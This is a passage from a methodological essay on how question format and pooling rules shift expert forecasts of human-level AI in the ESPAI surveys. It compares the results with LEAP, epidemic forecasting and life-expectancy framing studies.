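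Fixed-years respondents have a different problem, which would remain even if the curve passed through all their answers. Suppose Gina says 4%, 9% and 20% for 10, 20 and 50 years. She hasn't said when she expects to reach 50%, or whether she ever will. Any median that an analyst assigns to her is pure extrapolation, and it depends heavily on the type of curve. Here are three that all come within about a percentage point of what she said:

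| | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 93 years | Year of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina's answers | 4% | 9% | 20% | not asked | not asked |
| Exponential (a gamma curve) | 4% | 9% | 20% | 34% | 155 |
| Log-normal (a bell curve on a logarithmic time scale) | 4% | 9% | 20% | 31% | 234 |
| A curve that levels off at 40% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 29% | never |

The last curve may be the right one if Gina doubts that the event will ever happen. No gamma curve can represent that doubt, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. The gamma fit instead represents her as certain that the event will happen, but late.

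Many respondents are like Gina. On the FAOL question, the median answer for 50 years was 10%, so at least half of the fixed-years respondents were still far below 50% at the last year they were asked about. Even the mean was only 24.7%. The published FAOL date of 2116 was 93 years after the survey, so every fixed-years respondent contributed a value from a part of the curve at least 43 years past the last year in the question. The HLMI date of 2047 is much better supported because it was 24 years away and the questions covered 20 and 40 years.

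### Testing other curves

Adamczewski points out that Grace and colleagues never justified their choice of the gamma distribution, and he knows of no strong argument for any particular family of distributions. Overriding what someone said can make sense when a theory supports the curve. For example, an analyst might reasonably impose a bell curve if experts thought of a quantity as the sum of many small independent contributions, but no comparable theory applies to the arrival of HLMI.

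So he refitted the 2023 answers in several ways. One change was to the measure of error. In place of squared error he used the log loss,

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left[p_i\log F(t_i) + (1-p_i)\log(1-F(t_i))\right].$$

If someone says 90% and the curve approaches 100%, $\log(1-F)$ approaches minus infinity and the loss grows without limit. The fit can no longer ignore Hugo's third answer while adding only 0.01 to the loss. As expected, the log loss removed the worst individual fits. Adamczewski informally estimates that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers, while the median fit is acceptable and most of the squared-error fits are close to the log-loss ones.

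He also tried the Weibull distribution, another two-parameter family of curves for waiting times, and the generalised gamma, which has three parameters but apparently still can't pass through every possible set of three points. (He concluded this from his attempts and has no proof.) Then he tried "flexible" curves of his own design, which pass exactly through every answer.

Changing the loss function had hardly any effect on the pooled curve, and changing the distribution family had barely more. Adamczewski calls the impact "minimal", which is easy to believe because he had some reason to hope for a bigger difference. He developed the flexible curves himself, and others get them through a paid service. Several of the gamma errors looked biased in one direction, and he writes that he still doesn't fully understand why they matter so little in aggregate. His best suggestion is that most of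 the fits were acceptable.

The averaging rule is probably part of the explanation. When analysts average probabilities, they need only the height of each curve at a given year, and squared error in probability measures how wrong those heights are. Hugo's curve is 132 years out at the 90% point, but at year 150 it adds at most 10 percentage points, divided by the number of respondents, to the error in the average. Gina's three curves have medians of 155 years, 234 years and never, yet at year 93 they are all between 29% and 34%. The gamma fit is crude, but it happens to suit the rule ESPAI uses. If the team averaged years instead, Hugo's 132 years and the gap between Gina's medians would enter the calculation in full.

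Adamczewski's result therefore supports averaging probabilities from fitted curves, but provides little evidence about averaging years from them. It is also more reassuring within the range of the questions than beyond it. Beyond that range, even a flexible curve is a guess, and agreement between several smooth curves can't show what respondents would have said about 2116.

### Fixed ranges and fixed quantiles in other fields

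Economists have long used a version of the fixed-years format. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters asks forecasters to divide 100% among a set of ranges for next year's inflation. Everyone sees the same ranges, so the published summary can be the mean probability for each range.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report averages for probabilities and medians for quantities. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public how likely each was. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress. In the same survey they asked for quantities such as the growth rate of the US economy, for which the median answer was 2.5% a year in every group.

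There is a practical reason for using the mean for scenarios. Suppose three people give slow, moderate and rapid progress these probabilities:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Second person | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Third person | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The medians add up to only 90%, while means always add up to 100%. The analysts can avoid this problem by taking medians of cumulative probabilities, as in the median pooling of whole curves, because everyone's last cumulative probability is 100%. But that only works when the options have a natural order.

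In epidemic forecasting, by contrast, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from many research teams by asking for values at a fixed list of quantiles. At the 25% quantile, for example, a team gave the number of deaths that it thought the actual count had a 25% chance of falling below. Because every team used the same list, the Hub could combine the numbers at each quantile without reconstructing any team's distribution. Cooke cites the Hub as a prominent adopter of quantile averaging.

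*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022), a later paper by the Hub's researchers, compares ensembles that weight teams by past performance with ensembles that weight all teams equally. It recommends an equally weighted median as a good choice for public health officials, because some forecasts were occasionally out of line with the reported data and teams that did well in one period did not reliably do well in the next. The Hub's format still suited this method, since the median is calculated on quantiles. But the format no longer affected the result much, because taking medians of probabilities would have given essentially the same forecast, with more work.

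### How LEAP asks and pools

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, in which 339 experts took part. For a yes-or-no event, experts give the probability that it happens by each of several dates, which is the fixed-years format. For a quantity, they usually give the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles.

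LEAP combines these answers in three ways, each for a different purpose. For quantities, the headline numbers are medians of the experts' stated answers, calculated without fitting any curves. When Murphy and colleagues write that the median expert gives a 25% chance of something, they mean the median of the experts' 25% quantiles. For questions where each person's probabilities have to add up to 100%, they use the mean, for the reason given in the table of scenarios above.

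The third method does need curves. To measure how much of the total spread comes from disagreement, Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each expert's quantiles and then average the distributions, as ESPAI does in its final step. They use a gamma curve for quantities with a limit on one side only, and a beta curve for quantities with limits at both ends, such as percentages. Unlike ESPAI, they minimise the squared error in the quantiles, so each curve matches the numbers the expert chose as closely as possible. They warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails, since no expert gave an answer below the 25% quantile or above the 75% one.

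LEAP's question about what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030 shows how much the methods can differ. The medians of the experts' 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are 9%, 18% and 28%. In the averaged distribution, the 25th and 75th percentiles are 7.3% and 34.6%, so the middle half is 27 percentage points wide instead of 19. Murphy and colleagues attribute 47% of the variance in that distribution to disagreement between experts. They also warn that the range from 9% to 28% isn't a typical confidence interval. The warning is fair because that range describes how uncertain individual experts are and leaves out most of the disagreement between them.

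In its eighth round (April 20 to May 11, 2026), LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then forecast when this would happen, assuming it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median probability of 80% and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

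This design works for people who think the event may never happen. Ben, who could not name a year for 90% in ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format, would answer LEAP's first question with 80% or less. He could then name a year for any probability in the second question, which is conditional on the event occurring.

But 2050 is then a conditional date, and it isn't comparable with ESPAI's 2047. To get an ordinary cumulative probability, one has to multiply the two answers:

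$$P(\text{by year } t) = P(\text{before 2100}) \times P(\text{by year } t \mid \text{before 2100}).$$

With the medians, this gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%, which is in about 2057 on a straight line between 2050 and 2065. Someone who takes 2050 as the year of even odds is therefore about seven years too early. The 2057 figure is itself rough, because the product of two medians isn't generally the median of the products. If the experts who give the latest dates also give the lowest probabilities, as seems likely, the true median could be somewhat different. Calculating it properly would mean multiplying each person's own answers, which requires a curve for each person.

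### Convenience and its limits

Cooke notes that people often average quantiles to summarise data without adding assumptions, although he doesn't know of any guidance that recommends it. The appeal is understandable, because anyone can check the mean of a list of years, whereas checking a gamma fit takes software and some trust. It's also good practice not to attribute answers to respondents that they didn't give, and a fitted curve does this for every probability they weren't asked about.

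Still, this only avoids assumptions about the shape of people's curves. The fact that one average is easier to compute doesn't settle what the disagreement between people means. Quantile averages often failed Cooke's test, so avoiding a little curve fitting would be an odd reason to choose them.

Curve fitting seems to distort ESPAI's pooled result only a little. A team that believes in averaging probabilities can therefore do so with fixed-probabilities answers, and shouldn't give up the better rule because of the format.

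The argument from convenience is stronger when the missing part of the curve is far from any point people were asked about. Gina's probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years can go straight into an average of probabilities, but they can't give a trustworthy median year. A team that wants to report people's median years should ask for them, and a team that wants a probability for 2100 should ask about 2100, as LEAP did, instead of extrapolating a curve from 2073.

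In ESPAI, respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities made much later forecasts than those who were given probabilities and asked for years. A team that chooses the fixed-years format to make averaging easier may therefore also be choosing a later date. If the format didn't affect the answers, the team could pick its averaging rule on the merits and then choose whichever format gave it the right points on the curve.

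## Randomised comparisons in surveys of AI researchers

The best evidence that the format affects the answers comes from ESPAI. Its organizers assign the two formats at random, so each round also tests the effect of the format.

### How ESPAI assigns the two formats

In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues assigned people to the two question formats in a 1:1 ratio and kept each person on the same format throughout the survey to minimise confusion. Someone who named years for HLMI also named years for the later, narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel.

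AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the wording from the first round. Both versions start with the same definition of HLMI and tell respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The fixed-probabilities version then reads, "How many years until you expect: a 10% probability of HLMI existing?", and repeats the question for 50% and 90%. The fixed-years version reads, "How likely is it that HLMI exists: in 10 years?", and repeats the question for 20 and 40 years.

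The questions about occupations and narrow tasks use 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues' paper on the 2016 round gives the years as 10, 25 and 50, which doesn't match the questionnaire. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) has the same two HLMI questions, including the mistaken 40 years, so the second round repeated the experiment almost exactly.

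For HLMI, the two versions differ only in whether respondents are given years and asked for probabilities, or given probabilities and asked for years. For occupations and tasks, the fixed-probabilities version also describes its three probabilities in words, as a small chance, an even chance and a high chance, while the fixed-years version has no such labels. The labels might affect how people answer, so HLMI is the cleaner comparison.

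Each respondent was kept in one format because someone who saw both might notice that their answers disagreed and adjust the second set to fit the first, which would hide part of the effect. But respondents reach the narrow tasks in the fifth part of the survey, after answering several other questions in the same format, so any format effect on the tasks could partly be a habit picked up earlier. This problem doesn't arise for HLMI, which comes in the first part.

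### The gap in 2023

The 17-year date for a 50% chance of HLMI comes from the 875 people who named years, and the 34-year date from the 837 who gave probabilities. At the combined date, 24 years away, the first group's curve is as far above 50% as the second group's is below it.

Grace and colleagues don't report a significance test for this gap. The tests they do publish compare the 2022 and 2023 rounds, using only the fixed-probabilities answers. But a rough calculation shows that chance can't be the explanation. At year 17 the fixed-probabilities group is at 50%. The raw fixed-years answers that Adamczewski tabulates put the other group at about 30% for the same year, so the groups are about 20 percentage points apart. Since a probability has to lie between 0 and 100%, the standard deviation of people's answers can't be more than 50 points. With groups of this size, the standard error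 of the difference is then at most

$$50\sqrt{\frac{1}{875}+\frac{1}{837}} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}.$$

The gap is about eight times as large as that, even in the worst case.

Data cleaning is a more serious worry, because random assignment guarantees comparable groups only before anyone removes answers. The team excluded 1,356 of 17,793 answers about dates (7.6%), and some of its rules affected only one format. One rule removed answers that lacked a number of years, which only fixed-probabilities respondents were asked to give. Another applied only to the fixed-years format. It removed sets of probabilities that added up to 100% if the same person had also given falling probabilities elsewhere, because the team took this as a sign of misunderstanding.

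Still, these exclusions are too few to produce the gap. The final split of 875 to 837 is well within what a 1:1 allocation gives by chance. If the team excluded HLMI answers at the overall rate, restoring them all could move the first group's curve by at most 4 points at year 17 and the second group's by at most about 5. More than half of the 20-point gap would remain even if every excluded answer was as extreme as possible in the direction that narrows it.

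The question about retail salespeople shows the gap without any fitted curves. In 2023, the median fixed-years answer gave a 50% chance that machines could fully automate the job within 20 years, by 2043. Of the people asked instead for the year when the probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Taking the median of probabilities gives the same curve as taking the median of years, so without a format effect that share should have been close to half.

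### The gap compared with other differences

A gap of 17 years is large compared with the changes that usually attract attention in these surveys. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the combined HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two, and many people read the 13-year shift as a sign that researchers had changed their minds. They were probably right, because both rounds used the same mix of formats and the fixed-probabilities answers, taken alone, also moved earlier. After trimming the extremes, Grace and colleagues estimate that the average year for 50% in the fixed-probabilities group moved 12.5 years earlier (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4).

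If the team had given everyone in 2023 the fixed-years format, the new date would have been about 2057, and the shift would have been 3 years instead of 13. If everyone had received the fixed-probabilities format, the date would have been about 2040, and the shift would have been 20 years. A reader who saw only the dates would have drawn very different conclusions in the two cases about how much a year of AI progress had changed expert opinion.

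The format gap in 2023 was also larger than the gap between regions. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. The regional gap is only a correlation, because respondents were randomly assigned to question formats but not to regions.

Grace and colleagues write that the fixed-years format gave systematically later predictions in 2022 and 2023, as it had in 2016. They do not report the size of the effect for 2022.

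### The 2016 answers at 10%, 50% and 90%

The first round is smaller, with 352 respondents, but AI Impacts published its results by format in more detail. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists these median answers for HLMI and for occupations:

| | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Probability by 10 years | Probability by 20 years | Probability by 50 years |
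|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 5 | 13.5 | 20 | 30% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 30 | 50 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| One of the last occupations to go | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (by 40 years) |

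The three columns of years come from one half of the respondents and the three columns of probabilities from the other half. For HLMI, the median answer was 40 years among people asked when the probability would reach 50%, but 30% among people asked for the probability within 40 years. As in the retail example, these are plain medians, with no curve fitting.

The table allows a direct comparison in nine places, where the same year appears on both sides. The fixed-years answers are later in eight of them. The exception is the 50% date for truck drivers, which is 10 years for both groups.

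The two question formats give different answers at all three probabilities. One group gives a 10% chance that surgeons' work will be automated within 10 years, while the other gives only 5%. HLMI reaches 10% at 15 years in one format and at 20 years in the other. The first group gives a 50% chance that AI researchers' work will be automated within 50 years, while the second gives 10%. For surgeons, the chance by year 50 is 90% in one format and 50% in the other.

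For HLMI itself, the table can't show how the two groups compare at 90%, because the fixed-probabilities group put that point 100 years away and the fixed-years group wasn't asked about anything beyond 40 years.

The format also affects comparisons with other surveys. Earlier surveys by other teams had mostly asked for years. When AI Impacts compared its first round with them, it used only the fixed-probabilities median, which gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2057. The combined date was a few years later. Even 2057 was later than the range of 2035 to 2050 that AI Impacts cites from earlier work. It suggests that its more demanding definition of HLMI may be part of the reason.

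### Was the 2016 difference statistically significant?

The supplement to the 2016 paper includes a statistical test of the difference between the formats in the 2016 round. The main text doesn't discuss the test, so it is understandable that Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) wrote in *Forecasting Transformative AI* that "there was no statistical analysis to support" the difference.

Grace and colleagues took each respondent's median HLMI date from the fitted curve and regressed its logarithm on question format, gender, citations, seniority and region. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities format was −0.34 (standard error 0.17, p = 0.044). Since $e^{-0.34} \approx 0.71$, people who named years had medians about 29% closer to the present than similar people who gave probabilities.

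This is only modest evidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% closer to about 49% closer, so the 2016 data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to a factor of two. Many of the fixed-years medians are also extrapolations, because the typical respondent in that group gave a probability of only 30% for the last year asked about. The team used a robust regression, which gives less weight to outlying values. This reduces the influence of a few extremely late dates, but the results still depend on extrapolated medians.

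The 2016 regression also showed a much larger difference by region of study than by question format. The coefficient for having studied in North America instead of Asia was 1.05, which corresponds to dates nearly three times as far away.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues were wrong that there was no test, but they had a point that there was little evidence. Their survey couldn't add to it, because they asked for years at fixed probabilities in all their questions about when AI would reach a given level. The 2023 round, which had more than six times as many HLMI answers, settles the matter for HLMI.

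### Narrow tasks

The results are less clear for the 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 round, which included beating professional testers at every Atari game, transcribing speech and proving publishable theorems. Each respondent got four tasks, and most median dates were within about ten years.

One reader of AI Impacts' results compared ten tasks at the 10-year mark and was not convinced that the fixed-years answers were systematically later. The reader counted five later, three the same and two earlier, but seems to have misclassified one of the five, transcribing speech. For that task, the fixed-probabilities median reached 50% at 10 years, while the fixed-years median for that year was 65%, so the fixed-years answer was earlier. The count should be four later, three the same and three earlier, which is even weaker support for a consistent effect.

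Ten tasks are not many, though, and nine of these comparisons were at 50%. AI Impacts gives the medians for all 32 tasks in both formats, so it is possible to compare every task where the two formats have a year in common:

| Level in the fixed-probabilities format | Tasks with a year in common | Fixed-years answer later | Same | Fixed-years answer earlier | Average fixed-years answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
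| 10% | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 9% |
| 50% | 17 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 63% |

The reader's doubt is fairly reasonable at 50%. If each difference were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur nearly a quarter of the time. The average gap is also small, at 7 percentage points.

At 90% the pattern is much stronger. People who named years typically gave 10 years for a 90% chance that a machine could fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store worker, while people who gave probabilities typically said 55% for the same 10 years. For answering factual questions using the internet, the corresponding figures are 90% and 50%. Coin tosses would produce a split as uneven as 14 to 2 less than 1% of the time.

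Random noise alone would pull the 63% average in the last row below 90%, because an answer can be 90 points below 90% but only 10 points above it. The count of 14 to 2 is better evidence, because each task counts once, as later or earlier, however large the difference. It still slightly overstates the certainty, since each respondent answered four tasks and the 16 comparisons therefore aren't independent.

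Only three tasks can be compared at 10%, because most people who named years put the 10% point within five years, and the fixed-years format starts at 10 years. The survey therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the format matters at low probabilities for tasks that people expect soon.

The medians are noisy as well. Between 24 and 52 people answered each task across both formats, so a typical median comes from fewer than 25 people. Many of them gave round numbers. For 15 of the 32 tasks, the median time to reach a 50% probability was exactly 10 years, and for nine tasks the median probability at 10 years was exactly 50%. With answers this coarse, a real difference of two or three years can easily show up as a tie.

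In the 2023 round, each task received around 250 estimates, so anyone could repeat this comparison with the public data and several times as many people per task.

So far, the effect on narrow tasks is clear at 90% and uncertain at 50%. For near-term tasks, the two groups roughly agree on the 50% date, but the people who name years give a much earlier 90% date. For HLMI and the harder occupations, the groups disagree about the 50% date too. AI Impacts' summary, that people "consistently give later forecasts" in the fixed-years format, fits HLMI and the harder occupations better than it fits the near-term tasks. AI Impacts adds that most of the effects had also appeared in earlier tests on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, so they aren't peculiar to AI researchers.

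### The larger gap between HLMI and FAOL

The format isn't the only feature of ESPAI's questions that moves the date, or the one that moves it most. Each round also randomly divided people between the HLMI question and the one about full automation of labor. With both formats combined, the pooled 50% dates were:

| Round | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
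| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

In 2023 this gap was about four times as large as the 17 years between the formats. It also seems to go in the wrong direction. AI Impacts argues that HLMI logically can't come before FAOL, and it is hard to see which occupation would be left if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet respondents put HLMI decades earlier. In the 2016 medians, they even put HLMI, at 40 years, before the automation of AI researchers, at 50 years.

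The question format can't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because the gap appears in both formats. In 2016, people who named years gave medians of 40 years for HLMI and 90 for FAOL. People who gave probabilities said 10% for HLMI within 20 years and 0.01% for FAOL, a thousandfold difference.

The choice of event cannot explain the format gap either, because the gap appears for both events. For FAOL, the group that named years reached 10% at 50 years, while the group that gave probabilities put the chance by then at 3%. Asking for years and asking about HLMI each produced earlier forecasts, so the difference is larger when the two are combined. The median person who named years for HLMI saw a 10% chance within 15 years, while the median person who gave probabilities for FAOL saw only a 3% chance within 50. All of them were machine learning researchers, randomly assigned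 to their questions.

The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways at once, which makes the gap between them harder to interpret. The HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, which the FAOL question omits. The FAOL question, unlike the HLMI question, comes after a series of others in which people forecast the automation of four specific occupations and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs.

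In the preprint on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues add two possible explanations from their experience of testing the questions. People may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Or they may read the FAOL question as asking when employers will adopt the machines, although the instructions tell them to consider only feasibility. The team doesn't know which of these matters. Random assignment shows that the differences between the questions together move the date by decades, but separating their effects would take further experiments that change one difference at a time.

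### What random assignment establishes

The format comparison is simpler because, for HLMI, little else changes between the two versions. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, and the gap between their answers is far too large to be chance, so the format must have caused it.

Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part, and they may not represent the field, so the 2047 date may not reflect what AI researchers in general think. The low response rate matters less for the format effect, because both groups came from the same pool of volunteers. Still, the people who didn't respond might have reacted differently to the formats.

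An average effect doesn't show how individuals react. The difference of 20 percentage points at year 17 could mean that nearly everyone gives a probability about 20 points lower in the fixed-years format. It could also mean that a fifth of people go from near-certainty to almost zero, perhaps because they misread the question, while the rest don't change. These would call for different remedies, but researchers can't distinguish them when each person sees only one format.

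Most importantly, the experiment doesn't show which format better reflects people's beliefs. Answering with years may make people's forecasts too early, answering with probabilities may make them too late, or both. Many respondents may also have had no settled view about HLMI before the survey, and each format may have led them to form a different one on the spot. In that case, there was no underlying belief for either format to measure.

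Grace and colleagues give the two formats equal weight, which is reasonable without knowing which is more accurate, but it doesn't remove the error. As a summary of respondents' views, the combined figure of 24 years is 7 years too late if the fixed-probabilities answers reflect what they really think, and 10 years too early if the fixed-years answers do. Grace and colleagues also count the gap as evidence against the forecasts themselves, because if seemingly unimportant changes to a question lead to large changes in the answers, even the average answer to any one version may be a poor guide to the truth.

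## Experiments on other quantities and explanations of the difference

ESPAI's random assignment shows that the question format changes researchers' forecasts, but not why. Psychologists have run similar comparisons on quantities with known answers, and economists have asked thousands of people about the date of their own death, which most of them have some idea of. The results are mixed, but they rule out several explanations of the gap between AI researchers' answers in the two formats.

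### Producing a range and judging one

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared the two formats using a probability wheel, a spinner with a coloured sector whose size represents a probability. In one method, participants compared a fixed probability with different values of an uncertain quantity until they found the value that matched. In the other, they compared a fixed value with different probabilities. Fixed values, the counterpart of ESPAI's fixed years, did slightly but consistently better. Participants' answers were more likely to rise along the probability curve, as they should, and the quantiles were more accurate and more precise. The method was also a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

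A slight advantage in quality doesn't imply a shift toward later values, so this experiment gives little reason to expect the same population to give dates of 17 and 34 years. Its task was also easier than ESPAI's, because participants only had to compare two options at a time, while ESPAI's respondents have to come up with a number on their own.

The format matters much more when people produce a range. When they give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer, typically only 30% to 60% of the ranges do. Klayman, Soll and colleagues found in 1999 that people were overconfident by about 5 percentage points when they stated probabilities and by 45 points when they produced 90% ranges. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson reported a similar difference in the same year. In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin asked people in two experiments how likely ranges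 of this kind were to contain the answer. The overconfidence almost disappeared, although the ranges and quantities were the same.

A plausible explanation is that people work from a few cases that come to mind. Suppose Eve thinks of five typical values and gives the range from the smallest to the largest, feeling almost certain that it contains the answer. If someone draws $n$ values at random from the right distribution, the chance that the next value falls between the smallest and the largest is

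$$\frac{n-1}{n+1},$$

which is only 67% for five values. But if someone else supplies the range, Eve can count how many of her five values fall inside it, and that share is correct on average. So the same few cases can lead her to a fair answer in one format and an overconfident answer in the other.

When people give date ranges that are too narrow, their 10% year is too late and their 90% year is too early. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* describes the same pattern for quantities in general, with people's extreme quantiles too close to the centre. If this were the only cause of the difference in ESPAI, the fixed-years answers would be earlier than the fixed-probabilities answers at 10%, about the same at 50% and later at 90%.

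ESPAI's near-term tasks fit this explanation fairly well, since the two groups roughly agreed on the 50% dates and differed mainly at 90%. HLMI doesn't fit, because the fixed-years answers were later at 10% and 50% too. Narrow ranges don't shift the middle of a person's curve, so they can't be the main reason for the HLMI gap.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, divided the range of possible answers into intervals and had participants estimate the probability of each one. This significantly reduced overconfidence in three experiments, whether the intervals were coarse or fine. A survey about HLMI could use the same method by asking for separate probabilities that it arrives in the next 10 years, in the 10 years after that, in the following 20, later than that, or never. Respondents would have to consider every possibility, including "never",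 which is awkward to express in ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format.

The psychologist Jon Baron is sceptical of keeping the old question and widening people's ranges afterward, though that would be easier than changing the question. In a comment printed in the blog post *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), he described overconfidence as a psychological problem that no mathematical method will fix consistently, though he thought some psychological manipulations "might help a lot". He also said that he didn't know this literature very well.

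### Asking people when they will die

Questions about life expectancy are closer to ESPAI's than most laboratory questions, because the answer is a date, often decades away. They also show that wording can matter a lot within a single format. In *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013) asked some people for their chances of living to various ages and others for their chances of dying by those ages. Across three studies with 2,300 respondents, estimated life expectancy was 7 to 9 years longer with the live-to wording.

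One explanation is that people asked about living to 85 think of reasons they might live that long, while people asked about dying by 85 think of reasons they might die sooner. ESPAI's fixed-years format resembles the die-by wording, since it asks for the chance that HLMI will have arrived by a given year. If that makes people think mostly of reasons to expect HLMI, they should give higher probabilities and therefore earlier dates. ESPAI found the opposite, so either this bias is weak among AI researchers or something else outweighs it.

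In *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*, Comerford and Robinson (2017) randomly assigned 417 people in the UK to one of four versions of a question, which differed in wording ("live to" or "die by") and format. Half gave probabilities of living to, or dying by, 65, 75, 85 and 95, and the other half named the age they would live to or die by. For the people who gave probabilities, Comerford and Robinson fitted a curve to the answers and took the age at which it reached 50%.

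With the die-by wording, people who gave probabilities expected to live nine years less than people who named an age. This is the reverse of ESPAI, where people who gave probabilities expected the event later. With the live-to wording, the two formats differed by a year or less, judging from the other gaps that Comerford and Robinson report. Compared with the live-to wording, the die-by wording lowered life expectancy by six or seven years among people who gave probabilities, but raised it by three years among people who named an age. A second study, on a representative UK sample, also found that people who named an age gave higher ages with the die-by wording, averaging 83.5 years compared with 81.7 for live-to.

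Comerford and Robinson couldn't explain the reversal. Part of the reason may be that some people take "the age you will die by" to mean an age by which they are nearly sure to be dead, which would be well past their median. ESPAI avoids this problem because its questions state the probability. Another difference is that most adults have a rough idea of how long people live and can name an age without thinking about probabilities, but no such figure exists for HLMI.

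*Family, friends and framing* (Teppa, Thorp and Bateman, 2015) surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the Netherlands and Australia. Its design is closer to ESPAI's because it asked for several quantiles. It also used both formats with the same people. Respondents first rated their chance of living to (or dying by) ages 75, 80 and so on up to 100, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then named the age they were equally likely to die before or after, and an early and a late age, each with 90% confidence.

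Teppa and colleagues did not calculate the gap between the two formats at 50%, but a straight line between their average ratings gives a rough estimate:

| Group | 50% point from the rated ages | Average age named for 50% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, live to | 85.6 | 78.3 | 7.3 years |
| Dutch, die by | 80.0 | 78.1 | 2.0 years |
| Australian, live to | 89.5 | 74.1 | 15.4 years |
| Australian, die by | 76.6 | 72.2 | 4.4 years |

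In all four groups the supplied ages led to a later date, as the supplied years did in ESPAI. Some of the difference comes from pooling, because the first column averages probabilities and the second averages ages. The Australian figures are especially doubtful. The ages that Australians named had a standard deviation of about 17 years, so some very early answers probably lowered the average, and 18.5% of the sample gave invalid answers to at least one task. The Dutch figures are more believable, and they differ by only two years in the die-by wording, which matches ESPAI more closely.

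The gap is wider at later ages. Dutch respondents given the live-to wording were on average 90% sure they wouldn't live past about 90, which implies a 10% chance that they would. When the survey supplied the age of 90, they put that chance at 36%. *Cohort and target age effects on subjective survival probabilities* (Wu, Stevens and Thorp, 2015) likewise found that people were too pessimistic about their overall life expectancy but too optimistic about surviving to advanced ages. People's curves seem to be flatter when they judge supplied ages than when they name ages themselves, much as with ESPAI's near-term tasks.

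### Testing the explanations on AI researchers

An explanation of the format effect has to account for three results from ESPAI. For near-term tasks, fixed-years answers are later mainly at 90%. For HLMI, they are also later at 50%. For FAOL, which respondents expect much later, they are later even at the 50-year mark, where both groups' probabilities are still low.

The table shows whether each explanation predicts later or earlier dates in the fixed-years format than in the fixed-probabilities format:

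| Explanation | Near-term tasks at 90% | HLMI at 50% | FAOL 50 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents produce ranges that are too narrow | Later | No difference | Earlier |
| They anchor on the years supplied | Later | Slightly later | Earlier |
| They spread probability evenly over the intervals | Later | Somewhat later | Earlier |
| They think mostly of reasons for the event | Earlier | Earlier | Earlier |
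| They start from the present and stop too soon | Later | Later | Later |
| They misread cumulative questions | No difference at 10 years | Later | Later |
| **What ESPAI found** | **Later** | **Later** | **Later** |

Anchoring means staying too close to a number one has already seen. If a survey asks about 10, 20 and 40 years, a respondent may suppose that the organisers expect HLMI within that range and move toward the middle of it. The life-expectancy studies offer some support for this. The ages supplied by Comerford and Robinson averaged 80 and those supplied by Teppa and colleagues averaged 87.5, and only the second set led to later dates than people gave when they chose their own. But the two studies also differed in country, response scale and curve fitting.

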